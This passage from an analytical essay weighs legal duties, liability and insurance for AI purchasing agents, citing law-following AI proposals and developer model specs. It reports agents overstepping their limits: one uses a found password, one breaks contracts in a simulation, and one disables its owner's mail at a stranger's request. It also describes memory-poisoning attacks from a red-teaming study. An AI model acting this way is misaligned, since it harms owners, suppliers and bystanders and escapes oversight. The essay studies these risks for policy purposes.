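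O'Keefe and colleagues mainly argue that replacing employees with software that obeys every order removes a check on illegal conduct. A human agent has to obey only lawful instructions and remains personally liable for crimes that the principal orders. Losing this check is most dangerous in government, where legal immunities already make it hard to sue. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore want software agents in high-stakes roles to be designed to refuse illegal actions, and regulators to test them before deployment.

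The human parties would keep their duties. The law could, for example, require developers to take reasonable care that an agent follows the law, or make deployers strictly liable if it does not. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, finds that existing law, including Spanish law, already has entities that bear duties without being full legal persons. But the idea is still debated. The Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) summarises discussions among more than forty scholars without claiming a consensus.

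A duty to follow the law would help the rival supplier whose private price list the purchasing agent copies with a password it found online, because unauthorised access can be a crime. It would do less for the supplier waiting for its last $2,000, because simply failing to pay a debt is generally not a crime, and O'Keefe and colleagues focus on core constitutional and criminal law and leave open which other laws agents should follow. R1 and R3 are private instructions, so a law-following agent could violate both without breaking any law.

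### What developers ask of their models

Developers already publish rules on how their models should treat outsiders. Anthropic, for example, asks its model Claude to be honest and considerate towards the other side in a negotiation, and to treat instructions in an outsider's email as information, not as commands. Claude should be courteous to another company's agent if that agent is courteous in return, and may be suspicious of one that acts in bad faith. The more harmful a business customer's instruction could be, the less benefit of the doubt Claude should give it.

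OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. Its core is a "chain of command" that determines which instructions apply when they conflict, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*. The company reorganised the document in October 2026 around five values, including minimising harm and acting with care. In one of the new examples, described in Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, a user wants ChatGPT to get a $150 airline fee cancelled by any means, but the airline makes exceptions only for bereaved passengers. ChatGPT may not invent a death in the family. It has to admit that it failed and ask whether the user will pay. In another, an agent booking a business trip may not exceed an agreed budget of $4,000, even if doing so would serve the user's interests.

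The airline example protects a counterparty at the user's expense, but another change may weaken such protection. The instruction to control and communicate side effects is now a user-level principle, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* explains that the instruction was previously at the root level, which only OpenAI controls, and that users can explicitly override user-level principles. A buyer could therefore waive a rule that partly protects suppliers and bystanders. This may matter little in practice, because the root level still covers violations of the law.

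A supplier can't rely on either document as it would on a contract, because it has no agreement with either developer. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI acknowledges its current models do not yet fully reflect the new Model Spec. Claude Opus 5 also broke some of its contracts in ContractSim, where the prompt prioritized the model's own payoff. At most, the supplier might use the documents in court as evidence of what a careful developer considers reasonable.

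### The objection that an agent can't pay

A duty usually works because someone suffers for breaching it. Riedl and Desai give the example of a human agent who is allowed to spend up to $100 to send a document but spends $150. The agent may have to pay the extra $50, and knowing this makes people careful. Software has no money or career to lose, so the same penalty doesn't deter it.

O'Keefe and colleagues reply that the law need not deter an agent if it can require people to build the agent to comply. A speed bump slows cars without a fine. The law already shapes companies similarly, by granting charters only for lawful purposes and requiring directors to watch for violations. This is a good answer to the claim that duties for software make no sense. But it works only if developers can build such an agent, and training so far produces only a tendency to comply. Applying most laws also requires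 interpreting meaning, so a simple gate can't enforce them.

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, would instead give agents something to lose. They start with the problem of identifying an agent. In their example, set in 2030, a user lets Claude improve a slow internet connection. Claude creates seventeen copies of itself and consults other companies' agents. Three months later, the FBI calls because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody can establish which one approved the connection.

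Arbel and colleagues distinguish "thin" identity, which links each action to a responsible person, from "thick" identity, which separates one agent with lasting goals from another. To establish both, they propose the "A-corp", a company that people own and AI agents run. An A-corp could hold money, make contracts and be sued. Its actions would have legal effect only if they carried its digital certificate, which would be traceable to the human owners. Because the agents in charge would need the A-corp's money and computing power for their goals, they would have a reason to avoid paying damages and to keep out agents with other goals. Arbel and colleagues expect badly managed A-corps to run out of resources and disappear.

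That would answer the objection only if the A-corp had enough assets to cover the loss. An A-corp with $400 can lose no more than $400 over a $50,000 order. If one deal in 500 led to such an order, its expected loss would be 80 cents a deal, so it would not pay $1 a deal for a gate unless it also valued its future business. The supplier would recover less than 1% of its loss. The law would have to require minimum capital or insurance.

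Deterrence also works only on choices. Some of the violations in Unfinished-Bench were mistakes, and the threat of damages does not correct a misreading, though it could lead whoever runs the A-corp to pay for better checks. Competition could plausibly drive out the careless in the long run, but people would bear the losses in the meantime.

### How duties fail

Giving two parties the same duty can leave each relying on the other. Suppose the law splits every loss equally between buyer and supplier, and the gate costs $6 a deal instead of $1. If the supplier already checks mandates, only $10 of expected loss remains. The buyer's half is $5, so the buyer has no reason to pay $6 for the gate. The total cost is then $18 a deal, although the gate alone would cost $6. If each party wrongly assumes that the other is checking, neither checks and the cost is $100.

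Two checks may also rest on the same mistake. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break agents that had email, chat accounts and control of their own machines. In one case, two agents both correctly judged that an email was fraudulent. But both had relied on a chat account that the attacker claimed to have taken over, and if that claim had been true, their agreement would have been worthless as a check.

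A duty can also fall on someone who cannot see the act. Another agent in the study disabled its owner's mail system to protect a secret, at the request of a non-owner and without the owner's knowledge. Shapira and colleagues ask whether the fault lies with the requester, the agent, the owner who set no access controls, the developers of the software framework or the model's provider, but leave the question open. Calabresi's principle gives a partial answer. The requester could have avoided the harm with no effort, but may be impossible to find or unable to pay. Among the others, the framework's developers could set safer default permissions once for all owners. Otherwise, each owner would have to foresee the danger. An owner who knowingly removed those defaults would be the better party to hold responsible.

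Harm can also spread through agents whose owners never dealt with the person who caused it. One attacker planted a document in an agent's memory and could edit it later from outside. The agent shared a link to the document with a second agent without being asked, which extended the attacker's reach. The second agent's owner could hardly have guarded against someone who never contacted that agent.

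Harm can occur even when nobody breaks a rule. Suppose 200 purchasing agents read the same rumour of a shortage, and each orders $9,000 worth of the same valve. Every order is within R1, but together they total $1.8 million and cause the rumoured shortage. A hospital that needs one valve can't get it. No buyer could have foreseen this from its own ledger. A platform that handles all the orders could notice the surge and limit each buyer's share, so it is probably the cheapest cost avoider. But a broad duty to police agents would also give the platform an excuse to exclude competitors. Zhang and Xu warn that platforms may use safety requirements to protect their own assistants, and they recommend that refusals rest on evidence and be open to review.

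### Strict liability, negligence and compulsory insurance

Under a negligence rule, a party pays only if it failed to take reasonable precautions. A court can compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would have prevented. In the original example, a buyer is negligent if it saves $1 by going without a gate and causes an expected loss of $100. A supplier that skips the $8 check is not negligent if a perfect gate is in place, because the check would prevent no harm. A negligence rule can therefore give duties to several parties without making them all pay for useless checks.

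The drawback is that someone has to prove what the precautions would have cost and achieved. That is hard for a supplier and harder for a bystander, who may not know which company's agent caused the harm. But deployers would find it hard to argue that an agent's behaviour was unforeseeable. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that published incidents of agents exceeding their instructions have made this kind of harm foreseeable, even if nobody could predict the particular act. It also reports that California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the company developed and tested powerful models without adequate safeguards. That case may show how much care courts expect from developers.

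Under strict liability, a party pays for the harm however careful it was. The court does not have to judge its precautions, and the party has a reason to look for cheaper ones that no court would have thought of. The party also has a reason to use the agent less if harm remains despite reasonable care. But putting strict liability on the wrong party wastes money, as with the $17 lost by making the supplier liable. Strict liability also does little to deter a company that can't pay, which O'Keefe and colleagues give as one reason not to rely on liability after the fact.

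In a deal between a buyer and a supplier, it seems right in most cases to hold the buyer strictly responsible, unless the supplier provoked the order or knew that it exceeded the agent's authority. Outsiders need more protection, because they had no chance to inspect the agent, demand escrow or refuse the deal. If the deployer were strictly liable, outsiders would not have to prove what went wrong inside its systems. The deployer could then try to recover the money from a careless developer, which it can identify more easily than the victim can.

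Blycha and colleagues treat strict liability for deployers as an open question. They warn that if companies can't trace and insure the risk, its size will discourage them from using agents. They propose a register that ties every agent to an identified legal person, which would also help a victim find someone to sue.

Compulsory insurance would make sure money is available and could encourage precautions. An insurer should expect claims of $100 a deal from a buyer without a gate and almost none from a buyer with the perfect gate. If premiums reflect this difference, a buyer who spends $1 on the gate saves about $100 in premiums. If the insurer can't tell whether the gate is running, it has to charge both buyers the same, and the saving disappears.

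Tests alone would not support a low premium. If an agent places 3,000 orders without a violation, its violation rate is below about 0.1% at 95% confidence. At $50,000 per violation, that still allows for expected claims of up to $50 an order. Insurers also rely on losses being largely independent, and agents built on the same model may fail together. If 10,000 insured companies use one model and a faulty update leads to a single $50,000 order at each, claims would total $500 million. An insurer would have to limit how many of its customers use the same model, or hold enough capital to cover the claims from one faulty update.
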